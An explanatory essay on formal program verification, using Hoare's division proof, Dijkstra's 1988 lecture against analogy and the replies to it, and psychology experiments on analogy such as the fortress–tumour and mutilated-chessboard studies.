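# Dijkstra's case for program proof over analogy, and the limits of proof

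## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification means proving, by the rules of a logic, that a computer program meets a precise statement of what it must do, for every input the statement allows. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger W. Dijkstra (1930–2002) was among its earliest and most stubborn advocates. He thought programs were so unlike anything else in human experience that analogies with familiar things mislead, and that only exact, checkable reasoning keeps errors out. Critics reply that proofs can be wrong too, sometimes in ways no machine can catch, and that people have little besides analogy to go on when they meet something new. Judging these arguments requires some idea of what a proof about a program looks like, which a five-line program is enough to show.

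### Division by repeated subtraction

A program is a list of instructions that change the values of variables. For example, the instruction x := x + 1 increases x by one. A specification states precisely what the program must do. For a program that computes a result and stops, the specification usually has two parts: a precondition, which must be true when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it stops. Computer scientists write the program and its specification together as {P} S {Q}, where P is the precondition, S is the program and Q is the postcondition. This is called a Hoare triple, after the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. It means that if P is true when S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. So {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is true, but it would be false if the postcondition were x = 5.

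Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, the 1969 article that introduced the notation, took as his example a slow way of dividing one whole number by another. To divide a by b, keep subtracting b and count the subtractions:

```
q := 0
r := a
while r ≥ b:
    r := r − b
    q := q + 1
```

At the end q should be the quotient and r the remainder. Take as precondition a ≥ 0 and b > 0, and as postcondition a = q·b + r together with 0 ≤ r < b, which is the schoolroom definition of division with remainder. For a = 17 and b = 5 the run goes like this:

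| Passes completed | q | r | q·5 + r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

After the third pass r is 2, which is less than 5, so the loop stops with the answer 3, remainder 2. That settles the matter for 17 and 5 and for no other pair. What makes a general proof possible is the last column, which never changes. The statement "a = q·b + r, and r is not negative" is an invariant: it is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass through it. (In the middle of a pass it can be false. When r has dropped to 12 and q is still 0, q·5 + r is 12.)

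Before the first pass, q is 0 and r is a, so the invariant is a = 0·b + a, which is true, and r is not negative because the precondition rules out a negative a. Suppose the invariant is true at the start of some pass. The pass subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q, and (q + 1)·b + (r − b) = q·b + r, which is still a. The new r is not negative, because the loop begins a pass only when r is at least b. So the invariant remains true after each pass, however many there are. When the loop stops, its test has failed, which means r < b. Together with the invariant, this gives the postcondition. The argument does not use any particular value of a or b.

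We still have to show that the loop stops. Each pass lowers r by b, and r never goes below zero, so the loop must stop if b is at least 1. If b is 0, r stays at 17, the test 17 ≥ 0 stays true, and q increases for ever. The invariant still holds on every pass, since 17 = q·0 + 17 whatever q is. (If b is negative, r grows.) Hoare's own version required only that b be a non-negative whole number, and his triple is true even for b = 0, because a triple covers only runs that finish. He pointed out this gap himself. Today a program is usually called partially correct if its result is right whenever it finishes, and totally correct if it also always finishes. Apt and Olderog (2019) explain both terms with this same program in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*.

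Hoare turned such arguments into rules that apply to the text of a program. His rule for assignment works backwards. For a statement P to be true after x := t, P with t in place of x must be true before it. The expression (q + 1)·b + (r − b) above comes from two such substitutions. His rule for loops is that if {P and B} S {P} is a true triple, then so is {P} while B do S {P and not B}, where P is the invariant. Two years earlier, Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, had attached statements of this kind to the arrows of flowcharts and proved termination by finding a quantity that cannot decrease for ever, such as r here. Dijkstra later extended Hoare's backward reasoning to every kind of program statement and used it to develop programs and their proofs together.

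If the postcondition omitted r < b, it would require only that a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0, and the loop would be unnecessary. A program that sets q to 0 and r to a, then stops, would satisfy this specification for every input, and its proof is the first step of the proof above. But the program doesn't divide. Given 17 and 5, it returns quotient 0 and remainder 17. A specification that wrong programs can satisfy in this way is vacuous, and AI systems that write their own specifications have produced some like this.

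Even the full postcondition allows a wrong program, because nothing so far forbids the program to change a and b. A program that sets a to 0, b to 1, and both q and r to 0 also passes, since 0 = 0·1 + 0 and 0 ≤ 0 < 1. In *Euclidean division*, Filliâtre avoids this by making a and b inputs that the program cannot change. He wrote the program for Why3, a verification tool, and annotated it with the precondition, the postcondition, the invariant and the decreasing quantity r, so that software can do the algebra.

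### Why not just test it?

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) used a hardware example to argue against relying on tests. His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and one multiplication took some tens of microseconds. Trying every pair, he wrote, would take more than 10,000 years. At 20 microseconds each, the total is indeed about 11,400 years.

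Hardware is now fast enough to try every input in the example. At one multiplication per nanosecond, the job takes about 208 days, and a thousand processors working in parallel could finish it in five hours. Testing amounts to a proof when trying every input is feasible. But processors now multiply 64-bit integers, which makes 2^128 possible pairs, and testing them all at one multiplication per nanosecond would take roughly 10^22 years.

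Testers therefore check only a sample of cases. Dijkstra observed that the multiplier will perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications over its working life, yet its users need all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Testing therefore serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The only alternative he saw was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure, as the division proof does, instead of treating it as a black box. This becomes more pressing as programs grow. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N, so a program with a thousand components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

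A program can work on a good sample of inputs and still fail on one in between. Most physical objects are more predictable. A short test drive, for example, tells an experienced driver a fair amount about how a car will manage on a steep hill. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof tool Isabelle, uses an analogy to explain the difference. He compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The division program works on every pair of positive numbers anyone tries, but it never finishes when b is 0.

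### Who checks the proof

The argument above for the division program is a hand proof, which people write and check without a machine checker. Its readers fill in small steps from their own knowledge, and its reliability depends on their care. Proofs in full detail are laborious even for short programs. Hoare's formal proof for the five-line division program takes twelve lines, and Hoare called it "excessively tedious". After proving a two-line search loop correct, Dijkstra admitted that the "pomp and length" of the proof infuriated him, and that a programmer who had to supply one for every simple loop would never write a program of any size.

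In a machine-checked proof, the writer spells out every step in a formal language, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each one. The writer can be a person or an AI model and need not be reliable, because the checker rejects any proof with a bad step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay on proofs by AI coding agents, traces such tools back to Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn introduced in 1967.

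That moves the trust to the checker, which is itself a program and may have bugs. The standard remedy is to keep the checker small. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes the de Bruijn criterion, under which a tool stores the complete low-level proof so that an independent program can check it again later. The checking program can be short even if the proof takes up megabytes. In Lean, a widely used proof tool, the checker is a core called the kernel. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the much larger machinery that helps people find proofs does not need to be trusted, because the kernel must still accept whatever it finds. Anyone who wants the proof to hold for the compiled program, which is the version the machine runs, must also trust the compiler. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold in practice but has no proof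 itself, including the checker, the compiler and the hardware.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved in effect that no general method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This can seem to rule out proving programs correct. Division shows why no such method exists. Given any program X and an input, we can build a new program that first runs X on that input, discards the result, and then divides a by b correctly. The new program is a correct divider if X finishes, and otherwise never returns an answer. A method that could decide whether any given program is a correct divider could therefore tell, for every X, whether X finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

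However, the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and for the division program the special method was to notice that q·b + r never changes. The theorem does not limit proof checkers either, because a checker only has to decide whether each step of a given proof follows the rules, not whether the program is correct. But the theorem does rule out any guarantee of finding a proof. A person or an AI model has to come up with the invariant, and failing to find one does not show that the program is wrong.

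### Where an error can hide

A program with a correctness proof can still fail, but only because of an error in the proof, the specification, the model, or the trusted base.

An error in the proof is a step that does not follow. Suppose the loop tested r ≥ 0 instead of r ≥ b. For 17 and 5, it would continue past r = 2 and stop at q = 4 and r = −3. The equation still holds, since 4·5 − 3 = 17, so a hurried reader who checked only the equation and assumed that r is not negative would approve the proof. A machine checker would reject it, because r − b ≥ 0 does not follow from r ≥ 0. The checker would accept a false step only if it had a soundness bug, a flaw that lets it accept a false statement.

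No checker can find an error in the specification. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. The program that divides 17 by 5 and returns 0, remainder 17, has a flawless proof. A person could expose the error by comparing the specification with the purpose of division, or by running a single test on those inputs.

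The model is the mathematical description of the machine, the language and the surroundings that a proof assumes to be accurate. Dijkstra gave a program that divides a by b faster than repeated subtraction does. It doubles b until it exceeds a, then halves it back down, subtracting it from what is left of a wherever it can. Dividing a million by 3 takes 38 passes instead of 333,333. He proved the program correct, and noted that the proof assumes exact arithmetic on whole numbers up to 2a. On a machine whose integers go from −128 to 127 and wrap round at the ends, the program never finishes dividing 100 by 1, because the doubled value climbs from 1 to 64, wraps to −128, then becomes 0 and stays there. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the machine doesn't meet its assumption of exact arithmetic. Repeated subtraction avoids this problem because it never handles a number larger than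 a.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer used this kind of gap to object to program proof in principle. He argued that programs run on physical computers, and no theorem can guarantee what a physical thing will do. Paulson replies that this refutes only the claim that proof makes testing unnecessary. Hoare had granted much of this in 1969, when he wrote that even with the program, its compiler and the hardware design all proved, confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

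Practitioners can write down the assumptions behind a proof. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, do so in *What the Proofs Assume*. For the version they describe, the assumptions include that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that the hardware works as its makers specify. They advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about these assumptions instead, because they are "much more likely to cause problems" than the proof checker. This advice doesn't extend to proofs checked only by hand, since the proof itself could well be wrong.

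## Dijkstra's 1988 lecture against analogy

Dijkstra made his fullest case against analogy in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, a manuscript he dated 2 December 1988 and gave as an invited talk at a computer science conference the following February. It is known as EWD1036, its number in the series of reports he circulated himself. The talk provoked so much argument that *Teaching Computing Science* (Denning, 1989) printed it in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, with seven replies and an answer from Dijkstra. He proposed a first-year programming course, but began with how people understand new things.

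### Two breaks with experience

People usually cope with something new by linking it to something they know. In *The fruits of misunderstanding*, a 1983 forerunner of the lecture, Dijkstra gave the example of a man who sees the trees in his garden moving, hears a noise in the chimney, and calls both "windy". When he later goes sailing, the waves do not puzzle him. Dijkstra accepted that this works well enough while things change gradually. But he argued that when something has no precedent, analogies with older things are too shallow to help, and past experience gets in the way. He called such things radical novelties, and his examples included relativity, quantum mechanics, the atom bomb and the contraceptive pill. He thought people could understand a radical novelty only by approaching it with a blank mind and learning it on its own terms, as one learns a foreign language without translating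 back and forth.

Dijkstra claimed that computers are a radical novelty in two ways. The first is scale. A few hundred megabytes is about a billion times as large as one bit, and half an hour of computing is about a billion times as long as a microsecond. People manage large things by dividing them into parts, and the parts into smaller parts. A town has neighbourhoods, streets, buildings, walls and bricks. Different specialists look after the different levels of a town, but a programmer has to span the whole range with a single technology. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest scales, so if every part consists of ten smaller ones, a ratio of a billion takes nine levels. Dijkstra thought no single mind had ever needed to work with hierarchies that deep.

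The ratio alone proves little, since a city of 100,000 houses with 10,000 bricks each also contains a billion bricks. The argument depends mainly on the claim that one person must think at every level, and whether one person must do so depends partly on how people divide the work.

His second reason is that computers are digital. With most familiar devices, a small change has a small effect. Pressing a little harder on a pencil, for example, gives a slightly thicker line. Someone can therefore test a hammer on the smallest and largest nails in a range and trust it with those in between. Dijkstra said that this inference fails for programs, because changing a single bit can have the most drastic consequences.

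The division program from the previous section shows what he meant. If its loop test is changed from r ≥ b to r > b, it still divides 17 by 5 correctly, but it gives 15 divided by 5 as 2, remainder 5. It fails whenever b divides a positive a exactly and is right otherwise, so a test on a small pair and a large pair could easily miss the fault. On Intel-compatible processors, this change can amount to replacing "jump if less" with "jump if less or equal", two instructions that differ in one bit. Dijkstra concluded that there is no meaningful measure of distance in computing under which small changes have small effects, "and there never will be".

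### Bugs, maintenance and programs that want things

Dijkstra thought much of the computing vocabulary of the 1980s was an attempt to hide all this. "Software maintenance" suggests that programs wear out like cars. He told of an oil company that believed its Pascal programs did not last as long as its Fortran programs because nobody maintained Pascal. Measuring productivity in lines of code treats programming as manufacture and counts lines as output, when they are a drawback. "Bug" suggests a creature that crept in while the programmer was not looking. Dijkstra wanted people to call it an error, so that they would describe a program containing one as wrong rather than "almost correct".

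Dijkstra offered these habits as evidence that computers are radically new, because he saw them as efforts to deny it. This argument is circular, since only someone who already accepts that computers are radically new will see the habits as denial. Richard Hamming, one of the seven who replied, also pointed out that everyone else uses "software maintenance" to mean altering programs to meet changing needs.

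Dijkstra had a more substantial complaint about describing programs as if they were people. He had heard programs described as wanting, knowing, expecting and believing things, and he suggested that departments fine undergraduates a quarter and faculty members five dollars for talking this way. In *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), a talk to philosophers, he admitted how hard the habit is to resist. He and a hundred other scientists had once watched a microscope film of an amoeba dividing, and they all sighed with relief when the last thread between the two halves broke.

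Dijkstra's first objection to describing programs as if they were people was that it invites people to understand a digital thing by comparing it with themselves, and they think of themselves as responding smoothly. His second was that people act in time, so anyone who identifies with a program starts to imagine it running step by step. Dijkstra called this operational reasoning and considered it "a tremendous waste of mental effort", because the number of possible runs grows very quickly. He used a puzzle to illustrate the waste.

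### Thirty-one dominoes

Dijkstra's theorem is that 31 dominoes cannot cover an 8 by 8 board with two opposite corner squares removed, even though the areas are equal. The board has 62 squares left, and each domino covers two adjacent squares.

One way to prove it is to go through every possible placement of 31 dominoes and check that each one fails. A full chessboard has 12,988,816 different coverings by 32 dominoes, which gives some idea of the labour. The short proof begins by colouring the squares as on a chessboard (W for white, B for black, dots for the missing corners):

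```
. B W B W B W B
B W B W B W B W
W B W B W B W B
B W B W B W B W
W B W B W B W B
B W B W B W B W
W B W B W B W B
B W B W B W B .
```

Adjacent squares have different colours, so each domino covers one white square and one black, and any number of dominoes covers equal numbers of each. Opposite corners lie on the same diagonal and so have the same colour. Here both are white, and removing them leaves 30 white squares and 32 black, which dominoes cannot cover exactly.

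The proof works for any rectangle whose sides are both even, and there are infinitely many of those, so no search through placements could establish the general result. The condition matters because a 2 by 3 board without two opposite corners can be covered by two dominoes. Dijkstra concluded that to prove something about every member of a set, one should ignore the individual members and reason from the set's definition.

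He then applied this moral to programs. A claim that a program meets its specification is about every computation that could take place under the program's control. There are usually far too many of these to check one by one, but the program's text defines the whole set. So a programmer should reason about the text and forget for the time being that a machine could execute it. The table for 17 and 5 in the previous section describes one such computation, while the proof that a = q·b + r stays true covers all of them. The domino proof also uses an invariant, which is that the number of covered white squares equals the number of covered black squares. Both numbers are zero before the first domino, and each new domino keeps them equal.

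The puzzle makes finding the key idea look easier than it is. Colour is not part of the definition of the board or of a domino. Somebody had to think of adding it, just as somebody had to think of q·b + r, and nobody can learn how to do that by working with the definition. Dijkstra himself introduced the colouring with a comparison, telling his audience to colour the squares "as on a chess board".

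### A language nobody could run

He proposed a course that would teach logic alongside a small programming language. Students would learn logic as a set of rules for manipulating formulas, with "true" and "false" renamed "black" and "white" to stop them leaning on intuition. The language would have assignments, choices and loops, and proof rules like Hoare's would define the meaning of each construct, so students would learn what a loop is from the rule for proving things about loops.

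From the first day, the students' main task would be to prove that their programs meet formal specifications. Dijkstra said a program is "no more than half a conjecture", and the other half is its specification. One can prove or refute the claim that the five-line program, given a ≥ 0 and b > 0, ends with a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b, but the code alone is neither true nor false. The programmer's job is to prove the whole conjecture. To keep students from testing their programs instead, the university would make sure no computer on campus could run the programming language they used.

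Dijkstra answered those who thought this too hard for first-year students by saying that hundreds of them had successfully taken such a course every year since the early 1980s, but he did not say how well they programmed afterwards. Krzysztof Apt, a colleague in Austin who attended one of Dijkstra's courses, writes in *Edsger Dijkstra. The Man Who Carried Computer Science on His Shoulders* (2020) that Dijkstra also wrote an introductory textbook in this spirit with Wim Feijen. Apt adds that Dijkstra's method of deriving programs together with their proofs "never really caught on".

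### The seven replies

The respondents agreed with Dijkstra more than their tone suggests. David Parnas, a software engineer, wrote that good engineering courses already teach mathematics the way Dijkstra wanted, and that no engineer talks about how much electrons want to cross a capacitor. M. H. van Emden, a specialist in programming languages, thought the proposed course more valuable than the others in a typical curriculum. Hamming, known for his work on error-correcting codes, wanted to drop both "bug" and the anthropomorphic words. William Scherlis, an advocate of formal methods, agreed that formal methods should be taught from the start.

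Several of them doubted that computers are such a break. Parnas observed that older technologies can also be very sensitive to small changes. Near a resonance, a slight shift in frequency can bring down a structure. Hamming said that particle accelerators had also grown enormously, and that the telephone network was probably more complex than any computer. Scherlis pointed out that designers of large systems such as Unix deliberately aim for "coarse continuity", so that a small change in what users need requires only a small change in the system. He said they often succeed, though sometimes only by completely rebuilding a component out of sight. Scherlis's point is the best of these because it concerns programs themselves and treats continuity as something a designer can achieve or fail to achieve.

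Parnas and Hamming also questioned how much a proof is worth. People make mistakes in proofs, and mathematicians have had to patch famous ones repeatedly. Even a correct proof is about what Hamming called a paper program on a paper machine. Parnas argued that careful review can catch only mistakes in the mathematics, while testing can also reveal machines that do not behave as the axioms assume. He added that statistical testing can estimate how likely a program is to fail in use, though it cannot show that the program has no errors.

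Richard Karp, a leading designer of algorithms, thought Dijkstra had misunderstood mathematics. He argued that mathematicians discover things by trial and error, using pictures, analogies and examples, and that the proofs they publish are persuasive arguments that nobody formalises completely. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had attacked program proof on similar grounds in 1979. Karp saw a use for formal proof in short, intricate programs that coordinate several processors. For even moderately complex algorithms, he considered the detail required "beyond the limits of human toleration", and he thought the prospects of getting machines to supply it were bleak. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, because AI models write machine-checked proofs, but his account of how people find proofs does not depend on it.

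Hamming and the programming-language researcher Jacques Cohen objected to the domino example. Hamming called it fallacious to conclude from one puzzle that all programs would benefit in the same way. Cohen's counterexample was the four-colour theorem, the statement that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its proof relied on a large computer search through cases, and nobody had found a short argument to replace it. Cohen was right that some problems have no known equivalent of the chessboard colouring. But before that search, mathematicians had reduced infinitely many maps to a finite list, which is the kind of reasoning Dijkstra wanted.

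Almost nobody liked the ban on running programs. Karp predicted a fiasco on the scale of the New Math, an abstract way of teaching mathematics that American schools had tried in the 1960s. Van Emden liked the idea of a pure course in deriving programs but doubted that the symbols would mean anything to students who had never played around with programs that run or fail to run.

The deepest objection concerned the specification. Van Emden wrote that proving every program correct would remove only the minor part of the trouble with software, because people do not really know what they want from a complex system. They find out by writing a specification, building a program that meets it, running the program and discovering that they wanted something else. He therefore wanted students to run programs to debug their specifications. Terry Winograd, known for early work in artificial intelligence,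 asked what a formal specification of his drawing program would look like. Someone has to decide, for example, what should happen if he drags the cursor outside the window while drawing a rectangle, and Winograd did not see how anyone could do that without thinking about the program's behaviour. Karp quoted John Ousterhout, whose team was building an operating system called Sprite and had spent much of two years fixing faults caused by mistaken ideas about what the system should do.

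### The firewall

Dijkstra answered all seven together. He reminded them that his proposal covered only an introductory course and that a full degree would contain more. He also made a distinction that the lecture lacks, describing a specification as "a logical firewall" between two problems. The pleasantness problem is whether people would like to have a machine that meets the specification, and the correctness problem is how to design one that does. He thought the two should be kept separate because they call for different techniques, psychology and experiment for pleasantness and symbol manipulation for correctness.

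Dijkstra told those who doubted that mathematics could become much more formal that he had shared their doubts for years. In his experience, though, well-chosen notation made proofs shorter than prose did. He expected the informality of 1989 to disappear in about fifty years. He did not answer Parnas and Hamming's points about mistaken proofs or about machines that differ from their mathematical description.

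The firewall is a good but partial answer to Winograd. Once someone has decided what happens at the edge of the window, that decision can go into the specification, and a programmer can prove that the code respects it. But accepting the distinction also means conceding van Emden's point, because everything he and Ousterhout complained about lies on the pleasantness side, for which Dijkstra had no method of his own. The distinction also depends on people being able to settle the specification before they build the program, whereas Ousterhout's team learned what theirs should have been by using the system.

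### Which analogies fail

Dijkstra's claim that no measure of distance relates small changes to small effects is too strong. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, showed that many everyday programs are continuous, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to their inputs cause only arbitrarily small changes to their outputs. Sorting is continuous because if one number in a list changes by 0.1, the value at each position in the sorted list changes by at most 0.1. The length of the shortest route through a network, which Dijkstra's most famous algorithm computes, is also continuous, but the route itself can change abruptly. If two roads are 10 and 10.1 kilometres long and the shorter one grows by 0.2 kilometres, the shortest length rises by only 0.1 kilometres, but the best route switches to the other road.

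These results concern changes to a program's input. They don't apply when someone changes one bit of the program itself, as in the r > b example, so they don't refute Dijkstra's argument about errors. They also don't by themselves justify testing a program like a hammer, because someone must first prove that the program is continuous, and even a continuous program can compute the wrong thing.

Proving continuity is also error-prone. In *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference*, Lee, Rival and Yang (2022) found that the methods Chaudhuri and colleagues had published in 2010 and 2012 for checking continuity were unsound. The 2012 method considered continuity in each input separately, and wrongly assumed that this property is preserved when one part of a program passes its results to another. The function xy/(x² + y²), with the value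 0 when x and y are both 0, is a counterexample. It is continuous in each input when the other is held fixed. But if an earlier step sets both inputs to the same number, the result is ½ for every number except 0, where it is 0. Lee and colleagues think such faults are not hard to fix, but warn that they are easy to introduce and overlook. Even specialists who were trying to be exact had relied on the intuition that continuous parts make a continuous whole, and it took closer mathematics to reveal the error.

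Programs can also be "almost correct" in a looser sense. *Mathematics of Domains* (2015) argues that usable software, though full of bugs, is close enough to the ideal product to serve in its place, and that testing and repair get it that close. This measures closeness by how often users encounter failures, which Parnas's statistical tests can estimate. The measure is less useful when a single failure would be a disaster, or when an attacker is searching for an input that causes one.

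Dijkstra relied on analogies constantly. He compared the blank mind to someone learning a language and software testers to alchemists, and his term "firewall" is a metaphor. The domino argument is persuasive only if reasoning about programs resembles reasoning about boards. In *The fruits of misunderstanding* he had compared a program to a poem, on the grounds that nobody can write a poem without writing it, and had called a well-designed mathematical theory the "closest analogy" to good software. Yet in February 1989, the month of the talk, he wrote in *A few comments on "Computing as a Discipline"* that analogies between computing and the older disciplines were too shallow to help. He can hardly have meant this without exception, since the lecture places computing in the direction of formal mathematics and applied logic.

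Dijkstra did use particular cases in his teaching. Sorin Istrail, an admirer, recalls in Conduit's *The Slap* (2010) how Dijkstra set him a puzzle over lunch in 1986. Two players take turns placing identical coins on a table without overlapping, and whoever places the last coin wins. When Istrail reached for a pen, Dijkstra slapped his hand away. He then led Istrail to the answer by starting with a table the size of a point, then one the size of a coin, then one as big as two coins. The first player should put a coin in the exact centre and then mirror every move of the opponent, which always works because the coins lie symmetrically after each of the first player's turns. This argument covers all games at once, and Istrail found it by looking at members of the set one after another.

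Analogies and examples can suggest an invariant, but only the proof can establish it. That position is consistent, although Dijkstra did not state it in the lecture. Mark Guzdial, who studies how people learn programming, rejects the call for a blank mind altogether. In *Disputing Dijkstra, and Birthdays in Base 2* (Guzdial and Adams, 2020), he calls the lecture "wrong" because people learn by connecting new things to what they already know, though he grants that every metaphor has limits. Their disagreement is a question for experiments on how people learn, and the lecture reports none.

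Some analogies also become accurate because programmers make them so. Colburn and Shute (2008), in *Metaphor in computer science*, discuss the shopping cart on a website. A customer who sees "Add to Shopping Cart" expects a checkout, and finds one because the designers modeled the site on a real shop. Similarly, nothing in nature conserves information in a computer network, so programmers write code that detects and corrects lost bits to make the network behave as if information were conserved. Colburn and Shute compare invariants to conservation laws, except that programmers have to enforce them.

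The shopping cart analogy therefore belongs on the pleasantness side of Dijkstra's firewall. It helps people decide what the program should do, and a programmer can then write that down as a specification and prove that the program meets it. Dijkstra's warning applies when someone assumes from the analogy that the website will behave like a shop in cases nobody has specified or checked, such as two customers putting the last item in their carts at the same moment.

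Errors in specifications are harder for Dijkstra's course to handle. A student who forgets r < b in the postcondition for division can give a flawless proof of a program that never divides, such as the one in the previous section. The quickest way to notice the mistake is to run the program once, but the student has no machine that can run it. Working an example by hand, which is operational reasoning, would reveal the mistake just as well.

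## Experiments on analogy in puzzles and programming classes

Psychologists and teachers have run the kind of experiment that Dijkstra's lecture lacked, but not all of them tested the same use of analogy, and results for one use are little evidence about the others. People use analogies to find ideas, as when somebody puzzling over the dominoes thinks of a chessboard. They also use them to learn concepts, as when a teacher calls a variable a box, and to justify conclusions, as when a tester trusts a program on untried inputs because a hammer that works on small and large nails would work on every size in between. Dijkstra objected to all three uses, while Guzdial's reply to him is about learning.

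### The general and the tumour

The best-known experiments on finding ideas are in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). They gave students a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution Gick and Holyoak were looking for is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour.

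Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time.

In an experiment with 143 undergraduates, everyone who read a story was told that it might help with the problem. Of those who read about the attack, 76 per cent proposed converging rays, compared with 8 per cent of those who read no story. Some of the answers counted in the 76 per cent were incomplete, for example because they omitted that the rays must be weak. A third group read about a general who sends the same small groups down the same roads, but to stage a parade that the whole country can see, and 49 per cent of them proposed converging rays. The two stories describe the general's manoeuvre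 in almost identical words, so the difference probably comes from how well the general's problem matched the doctor's.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of structure mapping, published in 1983, explains why this should matter. In her account, an analogy carries over relations between things and ignores what the things themselves are like. An army does not resemble a ray, but it stands to the fortress roughly as the rays stand to the tumour:

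| Fortress story | Tumour problem |
| --- | --- |
| The fortress is in the centre of the country | The tumour is inside the body |
| The whole army cannot use one road | Strong rays cannot use one path |
| Small groups converge by many roads | Weak rays converge from many directions |
| The army captures the fortress | The rays destroy the tumour |
| Mines would destroy the army | Rays would destroy healthy tissue |

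The last row does not fit, because the army is the victim of the destruction while the rays are its cause. Gick and Holyoak noticed this, but most students still used the story. In Gentner's theory, people also prefer relations that form a connected system, such as a chain of causes. The parade story keeps the roads and the small groups but leaves out the reason for dividing a force, which is to overcome something without damage along the way.

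The attack story led people towards one good idea but apparently away from several others. Students who had read no story suggested an average of 2.12 other solutions each, against 1.17 for those who had read about the attack. Of the students without a story, 28 per cent thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, against 2 per cent of those with the attack story.

### Noticing the likeness

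In all of this work, the experimenters had told the students to look for a connection. To find out what happens without that help, Gick and Holyoak asked 27 students to memorise three stories, including the one about the fortress, in what looked like a memory test. The students then tried to solve the tumour problem. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of those 12 found the converging-rays solution. Of the 15 who were not told, only 3 found it, and 2 of those 3 said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

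Students did somewhat better when the fortress was the only story they had to memorise. Of 37 students, 43 per cent produced the answer before any hint (including two who had it before they read the story), and 76 per cent had it by the end. According to Pedone's (2001) summary of the early experiments, about 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 per cent solve it after reading a very different-looking story, and roughly another 50 per cent solve it once told to use the story. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

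People therefore seem fairly good at applying an analogy but poor at noticing one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that spontaneous transfer is much less frequent between problems from different fields with little superficial resemblance. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) had participants read a set of stories and later a second set, and say which of the old ones came to mind. New stories mostly reminded them of old ones with similar characters and objects. But when the same people judged how well one story supported conclusions about another, they rated pairs with the same causal structure higher.

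This supports part of Dijkstra's complaint. People are likely to think first of a comparison that shares surface features, and "software maintenance" may well have caught on this way, since people buy, use and pay somebody to fix both programs and cars. Anyone facing a radical novelty is also like the 15 students without a hint, because nobody yet knows which old experience is useful. But these results also count against his stronger claim that analogies with older things are always too shallow, since the fortress analogy worked for most people who tried it even though a fortress has nothing to do with medicine.

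The experimenters wrote the story to fit the problem, and the students read it minutes beforehand. So the high success rates show what people can do with a tailor-made analogy, but are weak evidence of how often they find a good one among everything they remember. Knowledge of the subject seems to help. In Novick and Holyoak's (1991) experiments on mathematical problems, mathematical expertise predicted who would transfer a solution, while general skill at analogies did not.

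### Dominoes in the laboratory

Psychologists have also studied Dijkstra's own example. For *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave different people different versions of the board with two missing corners. Its squares were blank, coloured, or labelled with the words "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People tended to find the parity argument sooner when the pairing was more conspicuous, and "bread" and "butter" worked best. Those words contain no more information than the colours, but colours on a board are so familiar that people can overlook them, whereas a square marked "butter" makes people wonder why the word is there.

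Kaplan and Simon also found that it helped to notice what stayed the same from one failed attempt to the next. Someone who keeps placing dominoes until only two squares are left will find that those two always have the same colour. This is close to the invariant in Dijkstra's proof, and people can discover it by trying individual placements, the method he presented as a waste of effort. *What makes an insight problem?* describes Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception to a general lack of progress in explaining insight as ordinary problem solving, in which people use rules of thumb to narrow a search.

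An analogous story can also help people solve the domino puzzle. In a 1992 study, Mary Gick and Susan McGarry first gave people a story problem that could be solved with the same parity argument. People were more likely to apply its solution to the board if they had first got stuck on the story in the way that people get stuck on the board. A failure that shows where the difficulty lies apparently helps more than a smooth explanation of the earlier problem. Didierjean and Nogry cite the study as evidence that transfer to this puzzle depends on how prominent the structure of the earlier problem is.

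According to *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess experts solved the puzzle better than other people and had less of an "Aha!" experience when they did. Colour matters in chess, where a bishop can never leave the colour it starts on, so the crucial idea was already familiar to them. A comparison between experts and other people cannot rule out further differences between the groups, but the result agrees with Novick and Holyoak's finding about mathematicians.

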